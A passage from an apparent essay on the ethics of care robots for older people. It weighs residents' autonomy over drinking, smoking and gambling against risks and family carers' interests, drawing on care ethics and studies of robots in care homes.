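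The researchers identified 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality (attention to each resident's needs and preferences), trust and safety. Autonomy came much lower. But the number of mentions does not show which value people would put first in a conflict. All the groups thought that if a resident refused to go to therapy, the refusal should stand. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide", and everyone except the residents wanted it to try to motivate the person first.

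That agreement did not extend to residents who want to walk back to their rooms alone. One caregiver said that some of them cannot assess the danger and that "safety comes first". This resembles Sorell and Draper's ranking, in which autonomy usually prevails but gives way to serious danger. But the caregiver's reason was partly soft paternalist, because it concerned residents who do not understand the risk.

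The study is also better evidence for a right to refuse help than for a right to receive harmful help. A resident who skips therapy only needs the robot to leave them alone, whereas a man who wants whisky needs it to do something. Only five of the participants were residents, and all five lived in a nursing home with staff nearby.

### A nightly whisky

An 81-year-old woman with mental capacity might ask her robot to pour the one whisky she has drunk at nine o'clock for most of her adult life, because her hands now shake too much to pour it herself. *Balancing individual rights and risks*, a review of research on drinking in residential care, notes that any amount of alcohol carries some health risk for older people, but that drinking adds to the quality of life of many of them because it is a pleasant habit and helps them socialise.

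The whisky matters as a choice even though she no longer thinks about it. Maitland describes George Agich's view that people mostly exercise autonomy in everyday ways like this, through habits that reflect who they are. It would be odd to respect her decision about an operation but overrule her about the whisky. The case involves nothing close to major harm, so the robot should pour her the whisky.

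Collopy would judge the danger of her falling on her way to bed by "solid predictors", not by the worst thing that could happen, as a cautious designer might. Years of walking safely to bed after a whisky are good evidence that she will do so tonight, unless her doctor has since prescribed sleeping tablets. In that case, even a soft paternalist could insist on making sure she knows that the tablets and the whisky are a bad combination, but repeating the warning every night after she has understood it would be nagging.

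Much the same applies to a man with diabetes who asks for cake, but frail people often eat too little. A robot programmed to account for his blood sugar but not his uneaten lunch might withhold the only food he was willing to eat that day.

### Heavy drinking with liver disease

Suppose that a man of 72 has cirrhosis, drinks most of a bottle of vodka a day and can no longer get to the shop, so he asks the robot for vodka. His doctor has told him that he will die if he keeps drinking. Liver failure is a major harm, so Sorell and Draper's exception would let the robot refuse. But he makes the same request every day, which gives his doctor time to assess whether he has the capacity to make it.

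If he lacks the capacity to make this decision, soft paternalism supports intervening. But a robot that just stopped bringing the vodka could still do him great harm, because sudden withdrawal can cause seizures in a dependent drinker and is sometimes fatal. Cutting down his drinking is a medical treatment, so the robot should follow a plan his clinicians have made.

If he has capacity, refusing him is hard paternalism. A 50-year-old with cirrhosis can have vodka delivered, and the argument for compliance is that the older man should be able to as well. Making an exception for him is also harder to justify if refusing would achieve little. Christiansen and Nielsen describe a woman with severe alcohol-related dementia whose care workers wanted her to stop drinking, while her relatives, out of pity, wanted her to have her daily beer. The manager called it "simply a nightmare". A man whose robot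 won't bring vodka may likewise find a friend who will. If he then stops using the robot out of annoyance, he also loses its help with meals.

A robot has options between supplying the vodka and refusing it. Alcohol Change UK's *‘Wet’ care homes for older people with refractory alcohol problems* describes one home in England and one in Norway for dependent drinkers who cannot or will not stop. The outcomes it suggests for such homes include better hygiene and nutrition and a life less focused on alcohol. A robot could work towards similar outcomes by bringing food with the drink or offering a smaller measure, provided that the man knows what it is doing. Secretly watering down the vodka would take the decision away from him.

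The robot's compliance is harder to defend here than with the nightly whisky, because a mistake about his capacity could kill him. If a doctor has recently confirmed that he can make this decision, and he has refused treatment, his choice should stand. Without such an assessment, the robot should first involve a clinician, and it should not stop supplying him in the meantime.

### A cigarette near home oxygen

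A 78-year-old man with lung disease uses oxygen at home, where he lives with his wife and young grandson. He asks the robot for his cigarettes and a lighter. Clothes, hair and bedding catch fire much more easily in oxygen-rich air, and they burn faster. Drinking adds to the danger. Haighton and colleagues include fires from cigarettes dropped while drinking among the signs of harmful alcohol use that home carers had seen.

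If he lived alone, far from any neighbour, he would mostly be risking his own life, and the reasoning about the vodka would apply. In a shared house, a fire could kill people who never agreed to the risk. The argument for compliance covers only risks to a person's own health, so it does not entitle him to the lighter. Refusing it for his family's sake is not paternalism of either kind, and a doctor's certificate that he had capacity would make no difference. His wife might say that she accepts the danger, but the boy is too young to accept it.

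The robot need not refuse to help him smoke altogether. If his doctor agrees that he can safely go without oxygen for a while, the robot could bring him the cigarette in the garden, once the supply is off and the oxygen has had time to clear from his clothes. Ordinary tobacco smoke indoors is a slower and smaller danger to the others than a fire. They can reasonably ask him to smoke outside without disputing his right to smoke.

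The Welsh care home managers drew a similar line. The resident who drank a bottle of wine each night could make his own decision, but one manager told the researchers that drinking which affects the person next door is "a different kettle of fish". It is less clear whether this reasoning covers the extra care a daughter provides after her parent's years of heavy drinking. A fire would endanger the wife whatever she chose to do, whereas the daughter is affected because she continues to provide care, so a further argument is needed to show that she should have a say in her parent's drinking.

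## What informal carers can claim for themselves

Whether a daughter should have a say in what her father's robot brings him depends on what she stands to lose and on how free she really is to stop looking after him.

### Six interests a carer may have

Relatives who want to restrict a robot may be protecting quite different things:

- **Health and time:** a wife gets up three times a night to help her husband to the toilet after he has been drinking.
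- **Money:** a son gives up shifts at work, or pays a bill that his mother can no longer pay.
- **Peace of mind:** a daughter lies awake wondering whether her father is all right.
- **Decent treatment:** a carer does not want the person she looks after to shout at her.
- **An expected inheritance:** children hope that the house will come to them one day.
- **Disapproval:** a nephew thinks gambling is wrong, or dislikes his aunt's new friend.

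The carer's health, time and money are the best grounds for limiting what a robot does, because she suffers a loss that she would avoid if the robot acted differently. Even so, the limit has to reduce that loss, and there should be no gentler way to reduce it. For example, if a husband agrees to have his drink at six instead of ten, his wife may sleep through the night without anyone refusing him anything.

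Worry is also a real burden on carers, but how much a carer worries depends on the carer as well as on the danger. If worry were enough to justify restricting a robot, the most anxious family member would set the rules. Worry is a better reason to give a carer some information than to stop the older person from doing something.

An expected inheritance gives a carer no claim, since the money still belongs to the older person. Even in France, where the law reserves part of an estate for the children, parents may spend everything before they die. Draper and Sorell report that participants in the ACCOMPANY focus groups did not think carers could block an older person's way of life to protect an inheritance. The informal carers themselves thought that only interests directly related to the care they gave were relevant. Disapproving of how the older person lives gives a carer no claim either,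 because the carer suffers nothing beyond the annoyance of watching.

Informal carers often have mixed motives. A daughter who is exhausted by her father's drinking may also want his house. Wanting the house does not make her less exhausted, but it is a reason to check what she says about the drinking.

### How caring affects carers' health

Carers have higher levels of depression, anxiety and moral distress, poorer health and a lower quality of life, according to research summarised in *Transforming recognition into responsibility* (Rechenmacher, 2026). The paper is about palliative care, so it mainly concerns people looking after someone with a life-limiting illness. These carers are often already grieving, and their situation is harder than that of a son who does his mother's shopping. Caring may also not cause all of the difference. Husbands and wives share a diet and an income, for example,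 and people in poor health may be more likely to be at home and available to care.

Elin Palm (2013), in *Who Cares?*, found little European research on informal carers, but much of it reported stress and social isolation. Long-term carers often gave up hobbies, holidays and seeing friends. The main causes of stress included how much care people gave, how long they gave it and how little choice they had about giving it. Twenty hours of care a week may therefore do more damage to someone who never felt able to refuse than to someone who chose it. The carer's freedom to choose also matters to the older person. Palm cites studies in which professionals described informal carers who had become abusive and who had seen caring as a duty rather than a choice.

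Rechenmacher acknowledges that poor health among carers does not by itself show that anybody owes them anything, but argues that several ethical theories that disagree about much else all give carers claims of their own. On this view, a carer's health matters even if her exhaustion never affects the patient. Some of the resulting duties set a minimum: nobody may expose carers to serious harm, exploitation or coercion for the sake of efficiency.

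But Rechenmacher addresses these duties mainly to clinics, care teams and their funders. An exhausted wife can claim respite care from them, meaning that someone else takes over for a while. It doesn't follow that her husband's robot should refuse him a drink. If no respite care is available, however, changing what the robot does may be the only relief she can get.

### Autonomy and the carer's lost choices

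Carers count in Sorell and Draper's six-value framework only because they help to keep the older person safe and in company. Sorell and Draper themselves object that their framework covers the threat carers can pose to an older person's autonomy, but not "the sheer hard work and sometimes sacrifice of their carers". Perhaps, then, an older person's autonomy should count for less the more their care limits other people's choices. A man who needed a lot of help would then be allowed to take fewer risks of injury, and his robot might monitor him more closely and report more to his family.

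The argument that carers' autonomy also counts has some merit. If autonomy matters because people should be able to run their own lives, it matters as much for a carer of 58 as for her mother of 84. A carer who has given up her job and most of her evenings has already lost much of her autonomy.

As a rule for robots, however, the proposal is too crude. Suppose a son washes and dresses his father every morning. This takes up a large part of the son's life, but it has nothing to do with how his father spends the evening, and it would be odd for the father to lose his say over that because he needs help dressing. The rule would also reward relatives who take over, since each extra visit they insisted on would give them more influence. It would be better to give less weight to the older person's choices only when they add to the carer's work, and only in proportion to the work they add.

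In reply, Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden their carers. They also limit the question to how a robot's design should represent carers' interests, not what would be fair to carers in general. The robots they have in mind are for people with "only moderate physical disability and near complete cognitive functioning", so they think trade-offs between autonomy and high dependence do not arise. It may be hard to say what carers have a right to know or veto, but "in general the burden of proof will be on carers".

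This is a sensible default. A robot's refusal takes effect immediately, whereas the extra care is usually only predicted, and a frail person needs some protection against relatives who hold the keys and the passwords. Sorell and Draper do not say what a carer would have to prove, but presumably she would have to show that a particular choice gives her substantially more to do and that milder measures have failed. The wife who gets up three times a night could show this within a week, but a daughter who fears that her father's drinking will make him ill in five years would find it much harder.

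The rest of the reply is weaker. The objection requires only that some autonomous older people overburden their carers, and Louis is one who does. He has capacity and walks with sticks, so he is the kind of user Sorell and Draper have in mind. Yet after one bad fall, his daughters-in-law had to take turns sitting with him for several days. Users' needs also change, so a robot that arrives when a woman needs help carrying things may still be there when she needs help eating. Other households, like the Marquises in New Hampshire, are outside the limits from the start, and Sorell and Draper's reply was not meant to cover them.

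### Weighing one interest against another

Jenkins and Draper hold that older people's interests are "not necessarily prior to those of their carers", so one has to weigh what each side stands to lose rather than give the older person the benefit of the doubt. They expect some borderline cases to be difficult. In a case they consider easy, an older person wants to gamble online for leisure. They call this wish relatively trivial and think it should yield to a carer's interest in not inheriting debt problems.

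The two approaches lead to different conclusions when there is little evidence or the interests are about equal. Sorell and Draper would then side with the older person, while Jenkins and Draper have no default. A carer who could show a serious burden might persuade all of them.

It is less clear who decides which interests are trivial. A game of poker may be what Louis most looks forward to each day. Jenkins and Draper count desires as interests, so by their standard a strong desire to play is not trivial just because poker is a leisure activity. Comparing a single game with a debt that took years to build up can also make the interest look small. It would be fairer to compare the whole habit with the whole debt, or tonight's stake with tonight's risk.

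### Louis's poker

Louis's daughters-in-law bring him food, clean his house and do his laundry. While looking after him, they found out about his poker losses, and they want the poker site blocked. Louis says that what he does with his own money is up to him.

Formal carers mostly agreed with Louis, as long as he had capacity, and some suspected the family's motives. A French formal carer told Jenkins and Draper's colleagues that some children curb their parents' spending because "it's part of their inheritance going out of the window". A Dutch formal carer made the same point about Louis's daughters-in-law.

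Some of the older participants were more sympathetic to the family. One in France said the children "have to pick up the pieces afterwards". One in Britain said that if Louis ran up a huge debt, had to sell his house and needed somewhere else to live, "then it does become a family problem". Others disagreed, including an older Dutch participant who said Louis was in charge of his own money.

The story mentions neither a will nor a debt, so both the suspicion and the sympathy go beyond it. Louis is losing his own money. On those facts, the family cannot meet Sorell and Draper's burden of proof. The weighing view doesn't help them either, because a hoped-for inheritance has no weight and there is no debt to weigh.

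Jenkins and Draper's easy case assumes that relatives can inherit the father's debts if he gets into any, but in England they generally cannot. A dead person's debts are paid from the estate, and whatever it can't cover goes unpaid. A son would normally have to pay only if he had borrowed jointly with his father or guaranteed the loan. In France, an heir who accepts an estate outright takes on its debts, even if they exceed its value. But heirs may renounce the estate, or accept liability only up to the value of its assets, so a French family that checks for debts first can avoid most of the danger.

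The family has more to fear while Louis is alive, as the British participant described. If he loses his house, one of his sons may have to take him in. A carer who lived with him would lose her home too. French law adds to the risk because the Civil Code obliges people to support parents and parents-in-law who are in need. In France, the two women's worry about Louis's money is therefore partly a worry about their own money. Adult children in England have no such legal duty.

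Draper and Sorell report that participants generally saw getting into debt as socially irresponsible. They suggest that this could justify limiting stakes to what the player can afford, and they would apply such limits to anyone who is autonomous but dependent on others, whatever their age. A limit suits the family's legitimate interest better than a block, since it protects them from the debt and lets Louis keep playing poker. He could even set it himself, because licensed gambling sites in Britain have to offer deposit limits. If he kept to an affordable limit and the family still objected, their only remaining grounds would be the loss of inheritance or disapproval of his gambling.

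Participants in every type of group also thought that Louis's sons, not his daughters-in-law, should deal with the matter. A few gave practical reasons, such as that he would listen to his sons more. But Jenkins and Draper conclude that being a blood relative mattered most, not how much care someone gave. If a carer's claim comes from the work she does, the daughters-in-law have the better claim to be heard about anything that makes more work. The sons' closer connection would matter mostly for the inheritance, which should not count.

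### What a dependent person owes their carers

Draper and Sorell argued in 2017 that dependence gives an older person a reason to use their autonomy considerately, rather than making that autonomy count for less. Someone who relies on other people's good will has a reason not to call on them unnecessarily. The more dependent the person is, the more reason they have to cooperate with measures that prevent emergencies or further dependence. They compare this with what a welfare state may ask of its citizens, such as taking precautions against infection and not using health services frivolously. A British participant in one of the older people's groups made a similar point about Louis, whose family do so much for him that "there's a bit of a quid pro quo there".

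Even if Louis has a reason to be considerate, that does not authorise a robot to make him so. People have good reasons to ring their mothers, but few would want a phone that locked until they did. Louis's reason affects what his family can fairly say to him and what terms he ought to accept before the robot arrives. It does not always count against asking a robot for things, since a woman who has her robot fetch her glasses spares her daughter the trouble.

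In *What About the Family?*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1990) had already argued more broadly that medicine's usual ethic of patient autonomy ignores the family's interests in treatment decisions, and that accepting those interests as legitimate would force basic changes in ethical theory and medical practice. On his view, patients have a moral obligation to try to protect their families' lives from the effects of their illness. The encyclopedia article *Family and Family Medicine* describes his work as pioneering at a time when bioethicists tended to treat relatives as a source of information about what a patient would have wanted.

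Applied to robots, this would mean that Louis ought to consider how his habits affect the people who look after him, which few would deny. But requests to a robot are smaller and more frequent than most decisions about treatment. Keeping someone alive for another year might use up a family's savings, which no single whisky could do. Hardwig's argument therefore applies more strongly to a widow's decision about whether to stay at home with a robot and her son's help four evenings a week than to her request for a drink.

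*The Poisoned Well of Utilitarianism*, in First Things, attacks his way of thinking as "pure utilitarianism" that could endanger weak and vulnerable people. The label does not fit well, because a man can owe his wife some consideration even if the greatest total benefit does not settle every question. But the danger is real, since a frail man surrounded by relatives may come to feel that everything he wants is a burden to them. A robot that counted everyone's interests equally and added them up would tend to favour the family whenever they outnumbered him.

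*Family Matters*, a thesis on the role of families in competent patients' decisions, responds more sympathetically to Hardwig's theory. It concludes that what justice permits within a family depends heavily on that family's history and relationships. A father who brought up his daughter alone can perhaps ask more of her than one who left when she was four. No manufacturer can know these things about a family, which is a good reason not to build a fixed weight for carers' interests into a robot's software.

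### Nina and the claim to decent treatment

Nina's daughter wants better treatment rather than less work. She dreads visiting because Nina has often shouted at her since the stroke, and two cleaners have refused to keep working there. The robot's rule that Nina must ask politely is based on a real design for the ACCOMPANY robot. Researchers in Siena gave that robot a touch-sensitive tablet, which the user squeezes when a request is urgent. The tablet shows an annoyed face if the user squeezes it for every request.

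In *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014), many focus group participants thought that the stroke might have caused Nina's rudeness, in which case people should tolerate it and the robot should do as she asks. Others took her usual politeness to her friends as a sign that she could control herself. Some of them approved of the robot's rule, because a more pleasant Nina might keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter. Other participants pointed out that rudeness cannot hurt a machine. A Dutch formal carer even thought a robot "would be ideal for getting rid of all your aggression".

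An older French participant said that if the daughter didn't like Nina's rudeness, she could visit less often. Draper and Sorell doubt it is that simple. They describe the daughter as a captive of Nina's behaviour, because a daughter's obligations arguably bind her more tightly than a job binds a cleaner. They add that if Nina cannot help being rude, her rudeness is not an autonomous choice, so respect for her autonomy is no reason to put up with it. Compassion may be a reason, but they think there are limits to what people should have to endure, even from someone who lacks capacity.

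The daughter therefore has a strong claim against Nina herself, but the robot's rule is a poor way to meet it. The rule responds to how Nina speaks to a machine, so it helps her daughter only if Nina becomes more polite to her as well. Nobody in the focus groups had seen that happen, and Nina already knows how to be polite. The rule could also backfire, because Nina may shout for her daughter if the robot won't fetch her glasses. Some participants worried about safety too, since the robot might mistake an urgent request for a rude one.

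Draper and Sorell suggest that it may be wrong to leave standing up to Nina to a robot, and that her daughter and cleaners should do it. The daughter could say that she will leave if the shouting starts, and then leave if it does. That is hard to do to one's mother, but it responds to what Nina has done to her daughter, and it does not deprive Nina of a drink.

They nevertheless conclude that a robot may insist on cooperation as part of a rehabilitation plan that its user has agreed to, much as a physiotherapist makes a patient repeat an uncomfortable exercise. They are more hesitant about using a robot to enforce good manners. In either case, the justification would be Nina's consent and the benefit to her, not what she owes her daughter. A milder option is that the robot could show Nina the annoyed face but still fetch her glasses.

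### Duties that home technology creates

The daughter's freedom to leave also depends on who else would do the work, and technology can change that. Palm says that patients who once would have stayed in hospital now go home with oxygen, dialysis or breathing equipment. Their husbands and wives, who may be frail themselves, can end up operating and maintaining it. Remote monitoring can likewise make a patient less dependent on professionals but more dependent on relatives. Health care planners tend to promote home care as cheaper and comparable in quality, but part of the saving may come from unpaid work by the family. A care robot could also shift work to the family if a council used it as a reason to cut home visits, leaving the daughter to keep the robot running and do everything it can't.

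This would continue a trend that began without robots. Meijer, Schout and Abma (2016), in *Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, describe a Dutch policy of reducing formal care and expecting family and friends to provide more care instead. The relatives they write about cared for people with severe mental health problems and found it hard to reconcile this with plans for their own lives.

Technology can also lead people to expect more of relatives. *Caring across borders*, an article about families spread over several countries, reports research on Taiwanese families who regard a video call as more dutiful than a text message. Relatives who seldom get in touch can seem neglectful. A robot with a screen might similarly make a son's weekly phone call look inadequate.

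Palm asks whether relatives, especially adult children, have a duty to take on such work. The philosopher Jennifer Parks defends a prima facie duty, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, to "hold" people in their identities. The idea comes from Hilde Lindemann, and roughly means helping people to go on being who they are when illness or decline threatens that. Parks thinks family and loved ones do this best because of their shared history. That is plausible for a daughter who reminds her mother of the songs she used to sing, but it gives the daughter no reason to clean the breathing equipment, which a stranger could do just as well.

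Even a carer with no duty to continue may be unable to stop. *Can Caregivers Ever Say No?*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, discusses life-sustaining technology that a patient can use only with an unpaid carer's help, and notes that coercive circumstances can leave the carer with almost no real option to refuse. The same may be true of the daughter whose father drinks. If no paid carer will come and he would otherwise spend the night in wet sheets, she hardly chooses the extra work. His drinking then burdens her in a way she cannot reasonably avoid, so she has a much better case for limiting what the robot brings him. If the council sent someone to help at night, she would have less reason to object to his whisky.

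## Care ethics and relational autonomy

Care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that grew out of the work of feminist thinkers such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, starts from relationships between particular people rather than from general principles. Care ethicists think that setting a father's interests against his daughter's misdescribes their quarrel over his whisky. The quarrel is not just between the two of them if night-time help from the council could settle most of it.

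Part of the complaint is that people who care for each other have a stake in each other's wellbeing. Slaughter (2023), in *Care Is a Relationship*, describes care as "an expansion of the self" to take in another person's interests. The daughter wants her father to enjoy his evenings, and he would hate to be the reason she fell ill. Weighing his whisky against her sleep ignores both facts. The other part is that how much their interests conflict depends on arrangements neither of them made, such as whether anyone else can come at night.

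### Tronto's elements of good care

The political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases and matched each with a quality that good care needs. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, summarise her account:

- **Attentiveness** belongs to "caring about", which means noticing what someone really needs. Tronto called ignoring others "a form of moral evil".
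- **Responsibility** belongs to "caring for", in which somebody takes on the job of meeting the need.
- **Competence** belongs to "caregiving", the work itself. Good intentions are not enough if the carer lacks skill or resources.
- **Responsiveness** belongs to "care receiving", in which the carer finds out how the other person has experienced the care and what they need next.

An older man might start asking his robot for a second glass of whisky because his hip keeps him awake. The robot may pour it competently, but somebody still has to notice the pain, arrange for a doctor to see him and check whether any new tablets work. Perhaps nobody will do this if his family assumes that the robot is looking after him.

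Tronto's account also covers the carer. She defines care as everything people do to maintain and repair the wellbeing of themselves, others and their environment, and says carers' needs must be balanced with those of the people they look after. By this standard, an arrangement that makes the daughter ill is bad care, even if her father is content with it. The four elements are more useful for identifying such problems than for deciding whose needs should take priority.

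### What others owe to carers

The philosopher Eva Kittay asked who should support the people who do the caring. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone depends on another person's care in infancy, and most people do again in illness or old age.
2. Someone who looks after a dependant often has to put the dependant's needs before their own, which leaves them less able to earn money or look after themselves.
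3. The carer therefore comes to depend on other people too.
4. Society cannot do without this work.
5. So other people owe carers enough support to do it without ruining their own lives.

Kittay models support for carers on the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby cannot look after its mother in return, so someone else has to support her. In *Just Caring for Caregivers*, Reiheld (2015) likewise argues that people have too long treated unpaid care as a private matter. In *Ethics at the Hinge*, Berlinger and Reiheld (2025) examine how health-care systems help to produce the burden on carers.

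Suppose the father has capacity, and his evening whisky means he needs help to reach the toilet at night. If the family must manage this alone, either he stops drinking whisky or his daughter loses sleep. Kittay's argument suggests another option, in which the public pays for someone to come at night. The daughter has a strong claim to relief, but mainly against the council, and her father need not give up his whisky.

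The claim is the daughter's, and she needs sleep just as much whether whisky or Parkinson's disease makes her father unsteady. Taxpayers may object to paying for a man's drinking, but she is not the one drinking. Their objection has more force where night carers are scarce, because the hours a carer spends with him are not available to other clients.

Money cannot remove the whole burden either, because the daughter may still worry and her father may refuse to let a stranger take him to the toilet. If the council sends nobody, Kittay's argument implies that it has failed the daughter, but does not settle whether she or her father should go without in the meantime. It does affect how long the father's whisky should be limited. If he drinks less because the council has not provided help, he is making up for its failure, so the limit should end when help arrives.

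### Designing a robot for the evening visit

In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, Aimee van Wynsberghe (2016) uses Tronto's elements in a method called care-centred value-sensitive design. Value-sensitive design builds human values into technology from the start, and van Wynsberghe takes those values from care ethics. She replaces responsiveness with reciprocity to stress that the person receiving care takes an active part. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* describes her method as arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots.

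The method applies only where a robot enters a care practice, which must respond to someone's needs through an exchange that both people intentionally take part in. Van Wynsberghe distinguishes needs from wants by saying that people need water but only want beer, and she says that a bartending robot doesn't meet a need. This seems to rule out the robot that fetches whisky, but she leaves open what people need to live well and allows that entertainment might count, so a long-standing evening drink might too.

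An evening visit is a clearer case. Imagine a widower of 79 whose son comes round four evenings a week to heat his supper, put out his tablets and drink a beer with him. The family is thinking of getting a robot to take over. Van Wynsberghe's six steps would go like this:

1. **Record the practice without the robot.** A researcher spends some evenings in the flat, reads relevant studies, and notes the setting, the tasks and the people involved.
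2. **Analyse the values in it.** The son notices unopened letters (attentiveness) and has taken charge of the tablets (responsibility). He often arrives late and burns the supper (competence). He also asks his father's advice about his own children (reciprocity). The researcher traces links to other care, such as the son's Monday call to the nurse, and includes the failings because they show where a robot could help.
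3. **Describe the robot.** It can heat a meal, carry a tray, give reminders and bring a beer, but it cannot reliably tell when the father is low.
4. **Describe the evening again with the robot there.** The researcher watches it in use if possible, and otherwise works from its intended use. Each rival design gets its own description.
5. **Compare the descriptions.** With the robot, supper is on time, the father misses fewer tablets and the son has his evenings free. But nobody sees the letters, the nurse gets no call, and the father has no one to advise.
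6. **Make recommendations.** These can concern the robot's design, how people use it, or policy. Here, the robot might do the cooking and washing-up while the son comes twice a week and spends the whole visit sitting with his father.

The team can repeat the steps as the design changes. For new robots, van Wynsberghe wants designs that preserve or improve the exchange between the two people. A robot waiter that replaces a human one ends the exchange between waiter and customer, and a robot that replaced all four visits would do much the same to the exchange between father and son.

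This aim could be hard on the son. Van Wynsberghe first developed the method for robots that assist nurses, who go home at the end of a shift. A son with a job and children may need all four evenings back, and the comparison in the fifth step does not show how much his rest is worth against his father's loss of company. She accepts that care ethics is only a starting point and that people still have to weigh consequences and duties.

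The method has also rarely been used. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that, despite the method's wide acclaim, no empirical study known to its authors had followed it. Landuyt's engineering thesis from Delft, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), is a recent attempt to apply it.

### What carers gain from caring

The son might also lose something if he stopped visiting. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2011 that debates about care robots had become "dangerously one-sided" because they ignored the value that giving care has for the carer. In *Out of control*, Peeters explains her argument in terms of virtues, which are dispositions to act well that people acquire through practice.

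Vallor emphasises two virtues. Reciprocity is a fair balance of giving and taking, and people who practise it learn that they may need to support others and that others may support them. Empathy is the ability to feel with another person, which a carer has to learn to do without being overwhelmed. If robots take over too much caring too early, people may never get enough practice at either.

This argument does not rule out every care robot. A son whose back would otherwise force him to stop caring for his father may be able to continue if a robot helps with the lifting. Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans (*The use of care robots in aged care*) reviewed 28 publications on the ethics of care robots and found that all five that took a care-ethical approach opposed replacing human carers. Some, including Vallor's, argued that robots should free people to provide care rather than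 relieve them of it.

Vallor's warning applies less to a son who has provided care for ten years, and so has had plenty of practice, than to a society in which few people ever care for anyone. She also thinks that people's wish to protect themselves from suffering can extinguish empathy, which may be the greater danger for an exhausted carer. If so, a few months' rest might do more for the son's empathy than continuing his evening visits.

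The son is also free to decline the benefit. It would be strange to deny his father a useful robot to make the son a better person. Pressure to keep caring for the sake of one's character would also fall mainly on women, who are more likely than men to provide long hours of care. Vallor's argument is more useful as a reason to ask carers which tasks they want to keep. For example, the son may be glad to hand over the washing-up but want to keep cooking Sunday lunch.

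### Relational autonomy and drinking alone

Suppose the family lets the robot take over all four evenings, and the son now comes only on alternate Sundays. Three months later, the widower, who used to drink one beer with his son, asks the robot for five a night. He has the capacity to make this decision and is mostly risking his own health, so if autonomy comes first, the robot should normally bring them.

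Relational autonomy is the idea that people form their goals and act on them within relationships, which can strengthen or weaken their ability to run their own lives. Li (2022) notes in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* that philosophers have not agreed on a definition, and defines it as the ability to make decisions and act on them with consideration of one's social context. Some philosophers go further and treat certain relationships as part of autonomy itself, but the weaker claim that relationships affect autonomy is enough for the widower's case.

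Li argues that designers tend to equate autonomy with self-sufficiency. Her example is KOMPAÏ, a robot that supports people as they walk, so they don't need a human helper. It can also deprive them of conversation. In a pilot study at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, she asked five residents and eight staff what makes care good. They stressed close relationships, attentiveness, respect and prompt help. One resident had waited at least ten minutes for someone to answer an emergency bell. A robot might shorten the wait, but that would do little for a resident who wanted company. The study is very small, and most of the interviewees were staff.

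On the relational approach, it matters why the widower's drinking changed. He may be drinking to fill lonely evenings. If so, he needs company, and a robot that refused to bring the beer would stop him drinking but leave him just as lonely. His son might come back for one evening a week, or a neighbour might join him for supper. The son also has a reason to help arrange this, because caring for his father after a bad fall could take up more evenings than the robot has saved.

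But perhaps the widower always wanted five beers and held back because his son disapproved. In that case the visits restrained him, and his drinking now may reflect his own wishes better than it did before. Relational autonomy would then give the family no reason to stop him. The same change in behaviour can therefore be a loss of autonomy or a gain, and the obvious way to find out which is to ask him. While they talk, the robot should keep bringing the beer, because loneliness doesn't remove his capacity to decide.

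### Hidden conflicts and family pressure

Emphasising relationships can hide a conflict between an older person's interests and their carer's. A son whose widowed mother stays at home with a robot's help may count her happiness as part of his own, but he still has to answer the phone at night. If his family describes caring for her as an expansion of the self, he may find it harder to say that he has had enough.

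Care ethicists can reply that Tronto insists on balancing the carer's needs and that Kittay's argument begins with what carers lose. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that some conflicts are real. That leaves a narrower version of the original complaint, that it is a mistake to look only at the two people in the house, since other people can often reduce the conflict.

Family pressure is a more serious worry. Li cites research on dying patients who chose hospital care mainly to spare their families, whatever their own preference. She considers some of these decisions a legitimate way of exercising autonomy, and notes that families in Japan and China commonly take part in medical decisions. But a father who gives up whisky because it upsets his son may be considerate or may be afraid that his son will stop coming, and he might tell the robot the same thing in either case.

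Relational autonomy also gives grounds for criticising families. Feminist philosophers developed the idea partly to explain how oppressive relationships damage people's ability to run their own lives. Someone outside the family could ask an older father in private what he wants and what he thinks would happen if he refused. A robot may help him speak freely, because he has less to fear from an argument with his son if he doesn't depend on him for supper.

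It is less clear what should happen when father and son have talked for weeks and still disagree. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues propose "democratic spaces" in which everyone involved, especially older people, has a voice in how robots are used. But giving everyone a voice does not settle who decides whether the robot should bring the fifth beer.

Defenders of care ethics can point out that weighing the two sides' interests also leaves hard cases open. Ranking autonomy first settles them, at least for a competent person in no immediate danger. A sensible combination would use care ethics to work out who visits, who helps at night and what the robot takes over, and would let the older person's choice stand if they can't agree. Critics could say that the ranking, not care ethics, then resolves the conflict. The ranking does settle the widower's request for a fifth beer, but he may not make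 that request if his son has started visiting again.

### What happened when care homes used robots

Yuan and colleagues compared real deployments with Tronto's four elements. They reviewed 18 studies, published between 2006 and 2022, of humanoid social robots in residential care. All the studies reported the experiences of both residents and staff, but none used Tronto's framework.

The robots were poor at attentiveness. One resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and its answer dismissed his concern. Another resident talked about traumatic memories that a song had brought back, but the robot kept playing music that made her sad. Staff often had to step in. In one home, a carer saw that a robot's wrong answers were confusing residents, so she answered their questions herself and had it play music instead.

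Many of the robots also gave staff more to do. Carers had to push one heavy robot long distances between rooms. They had to type what another robot, Zora, said, and its group activities took two carers, one for the robot and one for the residents. Some carers compared a robot that accompanied walking groups to another patient with dementia. It followed a fixed route at a set speed, so they could no longer adapt the walk to how people felt that day.

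A robot that monitored residents' safety at night also made carers less tired, and several robots lifted the mood of residents and staff. One man appreciated a robot that greeted him by name every day, and said that nobody else at the centre responded to him that way. In one study, the games that staff designed for the robot were more popular than the researchers' games. Yuan and colleagues conclude that designers should keep improving a robot after it arrives, but also ask whether something cheaper, such as a CD player, would do the job.

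Some of these failures, especially those in conversation, may already be out of date, since the review includes nothing published after March 2022. A larger gap is that Yuan and colleagues excluded studies in private homes, and they say their conclusions may not apply there. A daughter at home would have no colleague to look after her father while she restarted the robot. But she would only have to fit the robot around one person's habits, and she would know those habits better than most care home staff could.

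## Falls, monitoring and who is told

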